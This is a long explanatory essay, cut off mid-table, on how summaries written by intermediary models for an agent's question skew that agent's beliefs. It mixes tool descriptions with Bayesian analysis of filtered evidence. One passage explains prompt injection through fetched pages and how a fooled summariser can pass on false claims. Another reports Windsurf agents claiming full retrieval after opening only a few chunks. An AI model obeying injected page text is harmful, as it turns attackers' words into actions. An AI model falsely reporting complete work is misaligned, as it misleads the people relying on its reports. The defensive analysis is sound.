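# How query-conditioned summaries distort what AI agents believe

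## What is a query-conditioned summary, and why do agents rely on them?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools. It searches the web, opens files, runs code, and looks at each result before choosing the next step. When an agent needs something from a web page or a long document, it often sends a question to a second model, which reads the text and returns a short answer. The agent then works from that answer without reading the text itself. The answer is called a query-conditioned summary because the second model selects and words its content to answer that particular question.

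The source is the page, paper or file. The intermediary is the model that reads the source and reports on it. The downstream agent is the model that receives the report and reasons or acts on it without having seen the source. The request is the message the downstream agent sends to the intermediary. It differs from a search query, which goes to a search engine and brings back links.

A downstream agent is in much the same position as a lawyer who sends a junior to the archive with a question. Every line of the junior's note may be accurate, and the lawyer may still get the wrong picture, because the note covers only what the question led the junior to look for.

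### One fetch, step by step

Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its workings are fairly well documented. Its search tool returns only the titles and addresses of pages. Claude, the model that runs the session, uses another tool called WebFetch to learn what a page contains.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude does not see the full text of most pages it fetches. Claude writes a question, and a second model call reads the page and returns only the answer. For users who sign in with a claude.ai account on a recent version of Claude Code, the page is read by a subagent, a model that does part of a task in its own context (the text a model has in front of it as it works) and then reports back. Claude gives the subagent the page's address and the question. By default, the subagent runs on a model from Haiku, Anthropic's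 line of small, fast models. In other set-ups, Claude calls the WebFetch tool directly, and the model that Claude Code uses for background tasks reads the page. Users at the terminal can press Ctrl+O to see Claude's question and the answer.

The documentation gives little detail about what happens between question and answer. The best guide is an older inspection by the developer Mikhail Shilkov, *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025). Claude Code is not open source, so Shilkov watched the program as it ran and recorded each stage. Anthropic has since changed how the tools work, so his account describes an earlier version.

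In the version that Shilkov examined, Claude had to supply both an address and a question, and the tool never returned the page itself. Claude Code tidied the address, checked with an Anthropic server that it could fetch from that domain, and downloaded up to about 10 MB of the page. It followed redirects within the same site, but if the page redirected to a different site, Claude received a notice and had to call the tool again. Claude Code then converted the HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format with light marks for headings and links, cut the result at 100 KB, and sent it to Claude Haiku 3.5.

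The prompt that Haiku received began with the page text. Claude's question followed, and after it came an instruction to answer concisely and only from the content above. Four rules completed the template:

- keep every quotation to 125 characters at most, with an allowance for open-source software;
- put exact language in quotation marks and reword everything else;
- never comment on the legality of the prompts and responses;
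- never reproduce song lyrics.

The system prompt, where developers usually put background and standing instructions, was empty. Haiku had no information about the user's project or the purpose of the question beyond what Claude had included in it.

The 125-character limit on quotations allows about twenty words. A sentence that states a result and the conditions under which it holds is often longer, so under these rules it could reach Claude only in pieces or in Haiku's own words.

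Shilkov's sample request was to say what topics his blog covers and list the main categories or themes. Haiku returned headings such as cloud computing and infrastructure as code, with a few bullet points under each and a closing remark on who seemed to have written the blog. The answer is sensible, but the part that Shilkov prints doesn't show how many posts fell under each heading or whether the page had listed every post, and Claude would have had only the answer to work from.

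Anthropic has been open about the drawback of this design. Pahwa's *WebFetch is 'lossy' by design* takes its title from a phrase in an earlier edition of the tool's documentation. Pahwa works for Zyte, which sells a competing way to fetch pages, so he has an interest in criticizing WebFetch, but the passages he quotes are Anthropic's own. In one, Anthropic warned that when a result reports that a page does not mention something, it may be only because the request did not ask about it. In the current edition, Anthropic writes that the reply "can leave out anything on the page that Claude didn't ask about".

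Pahwa also quotes a note about a bug, fixed in version 2.1.212, that could pass the text of an error message to Claude as if it were content from the page. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a downstream agent has little to check a report against.

### General summaries, query-conditioned summaries and extracts

A made-up example shows how three things that an intermediary might return differ. Suppose a page describes a field trial of a fertiliser that the manufacturer paid for. Wheat yields rose by 12 per cent on irrigated plots and did not change on dry ones. An agent wants to know whether the fertiliser raises wheat yields.

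A general summary condenses the page for any reader, and a decent one would mention the dry plots and probably the funding. A query-conditioned summary might read, "Yes. In a field trial, yields rose by 12 per cent." An extract copies passages word for word, perhaps only the sentence that gives the 12 per cent figure and mentions the irrigated plots.

Let *S* be the source and *q* the request. A general summary depends only on the source, *r* = *g*(*S*), so two agents with different questions get the same text. A query-conditioned summary depends on both, *r* = *f*(*S*, *q*), so it changes when the agent's question changes, even if the source stays the same. An extract may also depend on *q* through the choice of passages, but every passage is copied from *S*.

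A general summary may include something the agent had not thought to ask about, such as who paid for the trial, but a query-conditioned summary includes it only if the intermediary adds it unprompted. An extract shows the agent the source's own wording, but not the text between the extracted passages.

Extracts can also mislead. *Platform Comparisons*, a set of independent tests of how six AI platforms handle web pages, describes a fetch tool in GitHub Copilot that returns excerpts ranked by relevance and marks where it has left text out. The tester found that the tool sometimes assembled the excerpts inaccurately or in the wrong order. Windsurf, another coding assistant, uses both summaries and extracts. Its reading tool returns an index of the page's chunks with summaries, and the agent then has to open the chunks one at a time. Agents often read every chunk when there were fewer than about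 14, but when there were 50 or more, they opened only a small share and often still reported that they had retrieved the full page.

### How common the design is

Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has nearly the same tool. The reference page for its *web_fetch* tool describes two modes. In the default "agentic" mode, an analyst agent reads the page and answers a prompt, and the full page never enters the main agent's context. In "markdown" mode, the main agent gets the page itself, cleaned of scripts and styling. Both modes cut content at 50,000 characters unless the developer sets another limit, and they leave a visible marker at the cut. In agentic mode, the marker appears in the text the analyst reads, so the main agent learns of the cut only if the analyst mentions it.

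The intermediary can use the same model as the agent it serves. Strands, for example, uses the main agent's model for the analyst unless the developer specifies another. In the coding agent Crush, according to the description of its *agentic fetch* tool, a small, fast model processes the page with the agent's prompt and returns a response. The description recommends Crush's plain fetch tool for raw content.

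Research agents, which may open dozens of pages for a single question, rely on intermediaries even more heavily. For example, in *Search More, Think Less*, Chen, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the electronics company OPPO trained a search agent that works on several parts of a question in parallel. Its page-reading tool takes a web address and a request, called an "information goal". A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then summarises the page for that goal "rather than producing a generic page summary".

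The team printed the full prompt for this reader. The reader must find the parts of the page that bear directly on the goal and ignore "unrelated or tangential content". It must then extract the most relevant information that supports the goal, keep the original wording as far as possible, and include all important details. Its output has three fields. "Rationale" explains why the extracted content is relevant, "evidence" holds verbatim or nearly verbatim passages, and "summary" condenses the evidence.

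This design is more careful than a bare answer, because the downstream agent can compare the summary with the passages it came from, but it has two weaknesses. The summary draws only on the evidence field, so a caveat that the reader dismissed as tangential is missing from both. The prompt also twice refers to material that *supports* the goal, and it has no field for contrary evidence. That wording is harmless when the goal is to find the year a company started, but when the goal is to confirm that a fertiliser works, a reader that takes it literally will return the results from the irrigated plots and omit those from the dry ones.

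The main agent in this system is likely to write goals that seek confirmation, because its instructions describe the page-reading tool as a means of "deep verification" and tell it to use the tool to verify promising pages. It is unknown whether the wording does any harm in practice. Chen and colleagues report that the agent answered 48.6 per cent of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, but they did not vary the reader's prompt.

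A subagent's final result is also a query-conditioned summary, but it can cover more than one page. The subagent works for an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among subagents. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the orchestrator receives only a subagent's final result, not its intermediate steps or their outputs. If a subagent opens ten pages and gives up on three, the orchestrator has this information only if the final result includes it.

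Anthropic treats this compression as the purpose of the design. Its engineers wrote that "the essence of search is compression" in an account of their research system, quoted by Simon Willison (2025) in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*. In that system, several subagents explore different aspects of a question at once, each in its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time). They then condense the most important material for a lead agent. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party digest of the company's advice, reports that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and typically returns 1,000 to 2,000. A subagent that uses 40,000 tokens and returns 1,500 passes on less than four per cent as much text as it used. Much of what it leaves out is surely menus, repetition and dead ends, but the lead agent has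 to trust the subagent's judgement about what was safe to omit.

The engineers reported that a lead agent with subagents did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which splits into independent lookups. The result shows that the whole system works on questions of that kind, but not that the subagents' reports were faithful, meaning that they stated only what the sources supported and kept what a reader would need to understand them correctly. The gain could also have come from working in parallel and from using far more computation, as such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

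Some fetch tools give the agent a page's text without having another model summarise it first. In the Claude API, Anthropic's programming interface for its models, the fetch tool retrieves the full text and Claude analyses it directly, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. Developers can turn on citations, which link a statement to a passage by its exact position in the document. A newer version lets Claude write code that filters the page before any of it enters the context. This filtering also discards material, and Claude has to decide what to keep before it has read the page. But code that selects sections doesn't change their wording, and a developer can inspect the code afterwards.

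This tool reads the source directly and returns the source's own text, but that text may be incomplete. The tool cannot handle pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript. In the tests in *Platform Comparisons*, it also stopped at a length limit, and Claude wrongly blamed JavaScript for the content that the limit had cut off.

### Why builders accept the loss

The most obvious reason agents rely on these summaries is cost. Developers pay for model use by the token, and web pages are long. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average 10 kB page, 25,000 for a large 100 kB documentation page, and 125,000 for a research paper in a 500 kB PDF. Replacing the documentation page with a summary of a few hundred tokens saves well over 90 per cent of those tokens for the main model, which is usually more expensive than the model writing the summary.

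The intermediary's reading also costs money. In the description of Crush's tools, the plain fetch is "faster and cheaper" for an agent that only needs raw content. An intermediary saves money when the page is long, the reading model is cheap, and the main model would otherwise keep the whole page in its context through many later steps.

Agents are also limited by the size of their context window. The research system that Willison describes had a window of 200,000 tokens. Eight large documentation pages would fill it, and one research paper would take up more than half. Everything else the agent needs, including the user's instructions, its plan and its earlier findings, has to fit in the same window. Subagents get round this limit because each has its own window. They also save time because several can read at once. Anthropic's engineers reported that parallel work cut research time by up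 to 90 per cent on complex questions.

Security is another reason to use summaries. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page in the hope that a model will obey them. Anthropic lists web page summaries among Claude Code's safeguards against such attacks, because Claude receives the separate call's answer instead of the raw page. In an earlier version of the page listing these safeguards, Anthropic wrote that WebFetch used a separate context window "to avoid injecting potentially malicious prompts".

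This protection is partial. Shilkov points out that an attacker would have to fool the small model first and then the main one, through text that the small model had paraphrased. He also reads the template as an order not to obey instructions in the page, but the template he prints contains only a demand for an answer based on the content. The protection comes mostly from the separation between the models and the narrowness of the small model's task. A small model that falls for an attack can still pass a false statement to the main model in its own words, without the odd formatting or suspicious phrasing that might have exposed the attack.

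Copyright is a more likely motive for the wording rules than for the design as a whole. Capping quotations and banning lyrics make the assistant less likely to reproduce protected text at length. Shilkov offers this explanation as speculation. If he is right, rules written for legal reasons also limit how much of a source's exact wording the downstream agent can see.

For many tasks, relying on a query-conditioned summary is a good tradeoff. An agent that needs the current version number of a software library loses nothing when a small model reads the page and returns the number. Lost detail matters when the answer depends on conditions, disagreements or gaps in the source, and an agent that has not read the source may not know whether its question is one of these cases.

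### Where distortion can enter

We can use the fertiliser page again to follow a report from the first question to the final belief. Errors can arise when the agent asks for the report, when the summariser selects what to include, when it words the report, and when the agent interprets it. Any of these errors can occur without the others.

The downstream agent writes its request before it knows what the source contains. If it writes "Does the fertiliser raise wheat yields?", that is because it has no reason yet to ask about the funding. "Find evidence that the fertiliser raises wheat yields" is worse because it is a leading request, one that presupposes an answer or is limited to evidence on one side. An intermediary that follows such a request exactly will return a one-sided report without making any mistake of its own.

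Selection covers everything that determines which parts of the source reach the summary. Some of it happens before a model reads the text, when a converter drops a table or the tool cuts a long page at a fixed length. The intermediary determines the rest. If it reports the irrigated plots but not the dry ones, that is an omission, meaning that relevant content in the source is missing from the summary.

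A summary can select the right information and still mislead through its wording. For example, it may turn "Yields rose by 12 per cent on irrigated plots in one trial" into "the fertiliser raises yields on irrigated land", which presents the result of one trial as a general truth. Framing is a change of emphasis, tone or strength that shifts the reader's impression, and it can occur in a summary even if every statement in it is accurate.

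Reception is what the downstream agent does with the report. If the report doesn't mention funding, the agent may assume there was nothing to report. It may also treat one sentence from a small model as though the agent had read the trial itself. In this way, an accurate report can lead to a false belief. A poor report can do the same if the agent repeats it to the user as what the page says, despite having every reason to doubt it.

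## What can a reasoner properly conclude from evidence selected to answer its own question?

An agent that receives evidence it asked for must decide how much to change its beliefs. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the agent can describe how the intermediary chose what to send.

### Three trials and one report

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a treatment works and starts with a 0.5 probability that it does. A page describes three independent trials, each with a 0.7 chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 0.3 chance if it does not. If the agent read the page, it would assign a probability of 0.93 after three positive results, 0.70 after two, 0.30 after one and 0.07 after none.

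This agent asks an intermediary for evidence that the treatment works, without reading the page. The intermediary returns one positive trial if the page has any.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the agent treated that trial as if someone had picked it at random, the ratio would be 0.7/0.3, and the agent would arrive at 0.70.

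But the intermediary would have sent a positive trial from any page that had at least one. The probability that a page has one is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 if the treatment works and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.48, and the correct probability that the treatment works is 0.60. If the page had described ten trials, the correct probability would be 0.51, because even a useless treatment would almost always get at least one positive result in ten trials.

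The table gives the correct probability when an agent receives a single positive trial under different rules of selection.

| How the intermediary chooses | Chance of the report if the treatment works | Chance if it does not | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports one of three trials at random | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| Returns one positive trial out of three, if there is any | 0.973 | 0.657 | 0.60 |
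| Returns one positive trial out of ten, if there is any | 0.99999 | 0.972 | 0.51 |
| Returns every positive trial out of three, and there is one | 0.189 | 0.441 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the same trial is evidence against the treatment, because the agent can infer that the other two trials failed.

All four rows follow from one formula. Let *H* be the hypothesis and, as before, *S* the source, *q* the request and *r* the report. Then

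P(*r* | *H*, *q*) = Σ P(*r* | *S*, *q*) × P(*S* | *H*),

where the sum runs over all the pages that the source might have been. The factor P(*S* | *H*) describes the world, and P(*r* | *S*, *q*) describes the intermediary. An agent that takes the report at face value has left out the second factor.

### A summary cannot add evidence

If an intermediary's report *r* depends on the hypothesis *H* only through the source *S*, reading the report cannot, on average, reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis more than reading the source would. This is the data processing inequality, written I(*H*; *r*) ≤ I(*H*; *S*), where each side is the average reduction in uncertainty.

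Someone who has the source learns nothing more about *H* from the report, so the two together give exactly as much information about *H* as the source alone. That total also equals the information from the report plus whatever the source would add for someone who already had the report. This added information is the loss, and it cannot be negative.

We can measure the loss in the example in bits. The agent starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as in a fair coin toss. Reading all three results would remove 0.31 bits on average, while asking the intermediary for a positive trial removes 0.14. With ten trials, reading the page would remove 0.68 bits and asking the intermediary would remove 0.014. The longer page holds more than twice as much evidence, but an agent that asks the intermediary learns only about a tenth as much as it did with three trials.

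The inequality is guaranteed only if the intermediary adds no information from outside the page, and language models can break this condition. A model trained on text about the treatment may add something the page does not contain, and the agent cannot tell which information came from the page. The WebFetch template that Shilkov recorded instructs the small model to answer only from the page. If the model followed that instruction, the inequality would still hold.

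In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions. An experiment, in his sense, is anything that yields data whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, so a page and a summary of it both count. If someone could produce experiment B's output from experiment A's by discarding detail or adding noise, without looking at the world again, then every decision-maker does at least as well on average with A as with B, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if A is at least as good as B for every decision-maker, then B's output can be produced from A's in this way.

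For a reader who can use all of it, the full page is never worse than a summary. But which of two summaries is more useful can depend on the decision the reader faces. For example, one summary might report a trial chosen at random, while another reports a positive trial if there is one and "none found" otherwise. A doctor who will adopt the treatment only above a probability of 0.65 can use the random trial, which sometimes raises her probability to 0.70, but not the selected report, which never raises it above 0.60. A funder who will abandon the treatment only below 0.10 needs the selected report, because "none found" lowers his probability to 0.07 and a random trial never lowers it below 0.30.

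Blackwell's ordering assumes a reader who makes no mistakes and reads without effort. Roel and Staab (2021) derived conditions under which the ranking of experiments changes or even reverses because decision-makers hold false beliefs about the world or misperceive the information they receive. Limited memory also constrains readers. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe a computer system that receives facts about which of 100 people have a disease. The system cannot list all 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and it may not be able to remember or check everything it has learned.

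A short summary can be excellent evidence if the intermediary counts the results instead of choosing an example. If the trials are equally reliable, the sentence "two of the three trials were positive" preserves everything on the page that bears on whether the treatment works. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. An agent that skimmed a long page and took in one trial at random would gain 0.12 bits of information, while the count would have given it 0.31 bits.

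### The selection rule is part of the evidence

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The idea extends to any evidence whose content affects whether it reaches the reasoner. An intermediary that selects passages relevant to a request filters evidence in this sense, even if it doesn't favor any answer.

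Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, shows that the same report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. In his example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and announces that tosses 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports all the heads and only the heads, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. Yudkowsky concludes that the listener has to condition on the fact that a speaker following a particular rule made the announcement, not just on the tosses it reports.

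The statistician Glenn Shafer formalized this demand in 1985. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) restates that Bayesian updating on *B* is legitimate only if a protocol had singled out *B* as one of the things the reasoner might learn. He represents a protocol as a tree that branches at each new piece of information. Three yes-or-no findings have eight possible outcomes, which form 256 different events. The tree has only 15 nodes, including its starting point and its ends, and the reasoner is always at one of them. The formula for conditional probability can be applied to almost any of the 256 events, but most of them don't match anything the reasoner could have learned under that protocol.

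In a retrospective on his own work, Shafer traces the difficulty to Bayes. Suppose *A* has already either happened or not, and we learn that *B* happened without learning about *A*. Bayes' argument for the usual update then rests on a judgement that our learning of *B* was independent of the uncertainties in a bet on *A*. In our example, this judgement is false because whether the intermediary tells the agent about trial 2 depends on how trials 1 and 3 came out.

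Shafer's card puzzle is even closer to the agent's situation, because the probability depends on which question is asked. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021) retell it in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*. A pack contains only the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades, and a colleague holds two of the four cards. If the dealer asks, "Do you have an ace?" and the colleague says yes, the chance that the colleague has both aces is 1/5. If the dealer asks for the ace of hearts instead and the colleague says yes, the chance is 1/3.

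In Shafer's variation, the colleague is asked only whether she has an ace, and she replies, "Yes, in fact I have the ace of hearts." The chance that she holds both aces depends on how she decides what to volunteer. If she would always name a suit and would choose at random when holding both aces, the chance is 1/5. If she would name hearts whenever she could, it is 1/3. An agent faces the same problem when an intermediary volunteers a detail, because the agent does not know what else would have prompted the intermediary to volunteer something.

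Grünwald and Halpern worked out when a reasoner can ignore all this. They distinguish a "naive" space, which contains only the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated" one that also contains what the reporter would say in each state. Updating in the naive space gives the right answer when the report is equally probable in every state in which it is true:

P(report *U* | state *w*) = P(report *U* | state *w*′) for all *w* and *w*′ in *U*.

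Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The report is coarse because it is consistent with several states, and the choice among true reports must not depend on which of them is actual.

In one of their examples, two of three prisoners will die. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the others who will be executed, and the jailer names *b*. Naive updating raises *a*'s chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. But if *a* is the one to be spared, the jailer could have named either *b* or *c*. Let *p* be the probability that he names *b* in that case. The correct chance that *a* survives is *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 1/3 if the jailer chooses at random and reaches 1/2 only if he names *b* whenever he can. If a jailer who follows that rule named *c* instead, *a* could be certain that he will die.

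The intermediary in the trial example breaks the condition in a similar way. Suppose it picks at random among the positive trials. If trial 2 is the only positive one, the intermediary will report it, but if all three are positive, it reports trial 2 with probability 1/3. A report of trial 2 is therefore slight evidence that the others were negative, which is why the correct probability is 0.60 instead of 0.70.

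*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) notes that the condition holds automatically when the possible reports do not overlap and together cover every case. The two answers to "Does the page describe any positive trial?" meet this requirement, because every page fits exactly one of them. An agent with an accurate reader can therefore replace "trial 2 was positive" with "the page has at least one positive trial", update in the ordinary way, and get 0.60, but only if it remembers its question.

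Often, though, the selection rule is partly unknown. Bayesians often reply to Shafer that one should condition on everything one learns, including the fact that one learned it. He answers that this already presupposes a protocol, and that in many cases nobody can supply one. Grünwald and Halpern accept much of this practical worry, noting that a reasoner may discover what kinds of message were possible only after hearing one. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes ways to update when the selection rule is unknown, which is more useful to an agent than giving up on probability.

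If the agent in the trial example knows that trial 2 was positive but knows nothing about why the intermediary reported it, the correct probability could be as low as 0.30 or as high as 0.93. The low figure applies if the intermediary reports that trial only when the others failed, and the high figure applies if it does so only when all three succeeded. A reasonable agent would not take those extremes seriously, but it needs some knowledge of its intermediary to rule them out.

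### What silence means

Suppose the intermediary replies that it found no evidence that the treatment works. If it never misses a positive trial, all three trials were negative. The probability of three negative trials is 0.3³ = 0.027 if the treatment works and 0.7³ = 0.343 if it does not, so the agent's credence that the treatment works should fall to 0.07.

Suppose the intermediary returns nothing 40 per cent of the time even when the page has a positive trial. The chance of "none found" is then 0.027 + 0.4 × 0.973 = 0.416 if the treatment works and 0.343 + 0.4 × 0.657 = 0.606 if it does not. The correct probability that the treatment works is 0.41. An agent that trusted the intermediary completely would treat this weak evidence as near-proof that the treatment fails.

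A longer page makes this worse. With ten trials, "none found" from a perfect reader would lower the probability to about 0.0002, but the same report from the reader that misses 40 per cent of the time would leave it at 0.49. A page with ten trials almost certainly contains a positive result, so if the reader finds none, it probably missed it.

The miss rate does not affect what the agent should conclude when a positive trial comes back. The intermediary's 60 per cent success rate multiplies both chances and cancels, so the probability stays at 0.60. The result changes if the intermediary overlooks each positive trial separately with a probability of 40 per cent. The agent's probability is then 0.26 after "none found" and 0.64 after a returned trial. A returned trial counts for slightly more here because a page with several positives gives the intermediary more chances to notice one.

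All of this applies only when the agent asked for the missing information. If it asked only for positive trials, the report would contain no negative ones whether or not the page had any. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and their absence from the report should not change the agent's belief about whether the page had any. Anthropic's old warning about WebFetch describes this case, in which a result may fail to mention something only because the request did not ask for it.

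Where a report ends can also be evidence. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky describes listening to a "clever arguer", someone hired to make the best true case for one side. The listener's confidence should rise with each point, then drop sharply when the arguer concludes, because he evidently has no more points. The same reasoning applies to an intermediary with room to list everything it found. But if a tool asks for a concise answer, the report may end early for reasons unrelated to the page.

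### When scepticism can undo selection

Economists have studied a more adversarial source than a language model, a reporter who wants the reader to reach a particular conclusion and can withhold anything but cannot lie. A sceptical reader can sometimes still work out everything the reporter knows. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains the classic argument, which goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. If the reporter withholds something, the reader assumes it is as bad as possible for the reporter's case, so withholding it no longer helps.

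Suppose the manufacturer of the treatment holds all three results and can prove any of them. The buyer assumes that every trial the manufacturer does not show was negative. A manufacturer with two positives would leave the buyer at 0.30 by showing one and at 0.70 by showing both, so it shows both. With one positive, it shows that one. With none, it shows nothing, and the buyer correctly goes to 0.07. In every case, the buyer reaches the same belief as they would from reading the whole file.

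The argument assumes a reporter who foresees the buyer's suspicion and responds to it. The intermediary in our example follows a fixed rule and sends one positive trial whether the page has one, two or three. An agent that applied the buyer's suspicion to this intermediary would wrongly settle on 0.30 instead of 0.60.

Ali and colleagues list other obstacles from earlier research. The reader may be unsure whether the reporter has any evidence, disclosure may be costly, and the reader may be naive. AI agents can face all three. If an intermediary sometimes misses things, the agent can't be sure what to infer from an omission, and a demand for brevity discourages the intermediary from adding facts. Ali and colleagues also show that the classic result can fail when the reporter has nothing to gain from full disclosure. For instance, if a buyer proved exactly how much she valued a product, the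 seller could charge her that much.

Competition between reporters is another possible safeguard. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) tested the conventional belief that competition brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated reader who knows the subject and the reporter's preferences well may not need competition. If the reader is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, although it can reduce how much the reader has to know when the reporters' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, good decisions require both competition and scepticism.

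An agent can imitate competition between opposing advocates by making two requests, one for a positive trial and one for a negative trial. Suppose both readers are accurate. If they find one of each, the page was mixed and the agent stays at 0.50. If they find only a positive, all three trials succeeded and the agent rises to 0.93. The two requests together yield 0.23 bits on average, compared with 0.14 for the single request and 0.31 for the whole page. With ten trials they yield almost no information, because almost every page has at least one result of each kind. Opposing advocates help much more if each presents all of its evidence.

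Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has two sides, but he notes that many questions have more. He also warns against dismissing unwelcome evidence just because someone filtered it. A correct reasoner still updates from 0.50 to 0.60 on the selected trial, so discarding it would also be a mistake.

### Why people fail to apply it

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for selection when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If the guess was "above", the computer then showed all the remaining numbers above 100, adding lower ones only if needed to show at least three. If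 the guess was "below", it did the reverse. Participants had to pass a test on these rules before they could start, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

After a guess of "above", any hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, so participants could correct for the missing numbers simply by counting each as 70. In one task, the four visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting the two hidden numbers as 70 brought the right estimate down to 110. A control group of 38 people, who saw the same visible numbers and a 70 or 130 in place of each hidden one, gave a median estimate of 110. The median was 120 among the 74 people who had to work out the hidden numbers.

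Enke scored the errors from all eight tasks on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Hiding some of the numbers moved people up this scale by 0.4 to 0.6 on average, but 87 per cent of participants with a stable method either made the full correction or made none. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce the error.

Most of them could do the arithmetic, since almost 80 per cent correctly answered a separate question about the average of numbers known to be above or below 100. Enke's explanation is that the hidden numbers never came to mind. In support, he found that people also averaged only the numbers they could see when the computer hid the others at random and there was no selection to understand. Making the visible numbers simpler or fewer reduced neglect by 0.2 to 0.3, although the hidden numbers were no easier to infer. A one-line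 hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the error roughly in half, with the median falling from 0.50 to 0.10.

The hint did not eliminate the error, even though the task was easier than real situations usually are, because participants knew how many numbers were missing and the exact rule that had hidden them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes.

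### What an agent must know about its intermediary

An agent has an advantage over Enke's participants and most readers of filtered evidence because it wrote the request, so it knows whether it asked for support, a count, or a yes or no. But that knowledge is easily lost. If the agent saves only the answer in its notes or passes only the answer to another model, the next reader sees a positive trial but can't tell that someone asked for one.

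The request determines only part of the protocol, so the agent also needs to know whether the intermediary returns an example, the best example or everything it found, and how many candidates it had to choose from. To interpret "none found", the agent needs the miss rate and some assurance that the intermediary received the whole page. It also needs to know whether the intermediary adds facts from its own training or reports results that the page does not contain, a risk the example leaves out. If a search engine chose the page because it matched the same one-sided question, the same formula applies to that selection too.

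The agent rarely needs exact probabilities. It needs to know how much more likely the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so it can ignore anything that changes both probabilities by the same factor. Where the agent is unsure, it can average over the possibilities. Suppose it receives one positive trial and thinks the page is equally likely to describe three trials or ten. The average chance of the report is 0.986 if the treatment works and 0.814 if it does not, so the agent should assign a probability of 0.55 to the treatment working. With one more request, it could ask how many trials the page describes and how many were positive.

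## What does the summary leave out?

Researchers have begun to measure how much intermediaries leave out, but a fact can go missing for more than one reason. If a report on the fertiliser omits the dry plots, the fetch tool may have cut the page before the paragraph that describes them. The agent may have asked only about irrigated land. Or the intermediary may have had the whole page and a question that covered the dry plots, and still left them out. The agent receives the same report in every case and can't tell from it which happened.

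### Text lost before the intermediary reads it

A length limit can cut more of a web page's content than it seems to, because the top of the page often holds very little of it. Agent Ecosystem Testing, the project behind *Platform Comparisons*, measured this with the fetch tool in the Claude API. On a short documentation page in HTML, the first heading came at character 21,009 out of 25,925, so menus, image links and product listings made up the first 81 per cent of the text. On a long page, the figure was 97.5 per cent. The Markdown version of the short page had 6,024 characters, and its first heading came at character 314.

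Menus can therefore use up a limit that counts from the top of the page. For Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the tester set a limit of 5,000 tokens and had Claude describe what it received. The text stopped partway through a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial started. Claude received the text directly in these tests, but an intermediary that received the same text would have had just as little to report on.

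Some research agents reduce the problem by cleaning the page first. *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026) describes a search agent that handles both images and text. Its page tool strips out navigation and boilerplate, truncates pages that are still too long, and has a separate model summarise the rest for the agent's current goal. That model must return an empty result if the page contains no direct evidence. When a page has been truncated, though, the model receives only the part that was kept, so an empty result may mean that the evidence was further down the page.

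Other tools remove the middle of a long output. According to *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI historically kept only the start and end, up to 256 lines or 10 KiB, whichever was smaller. The article also discusses research in which agents did not ask for the missing text. If that is typical, a visible marker at the cut, like the one in Strands, helps less than its designers might hope.

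### Matter the request did not cover

An intermediary that has the whole page can still judge what is relevant only from the request. *GACC-Bench* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing summaries written for one purpose on questions meant for a different one.

The main comparison used 62 sources, including documents, code and logs of agents at work. Each source came with two goals and a set of questions for each goal. One source is a study of how New York City took private property for public projects before and after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling. One goal is to understand how the city compared with national trends. Another is to understand the statistical evidence for a decline, and answering its questions requires regression coefficients and p-values. A summary written for the first goal has little need for p-values, so a model may leave them out.

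Each model was given a goal, but not the questions, and had to compress the source to 5 or 10 per cent of its length. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then answered the questions from the compressed text alone. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly at the 10 per cent limit.

| Model that compressed the source | Given the goal behind the questions | Given no goal | Given the source's other goal |
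|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57 | 27 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51 | 26 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36 | 13 | 11 |

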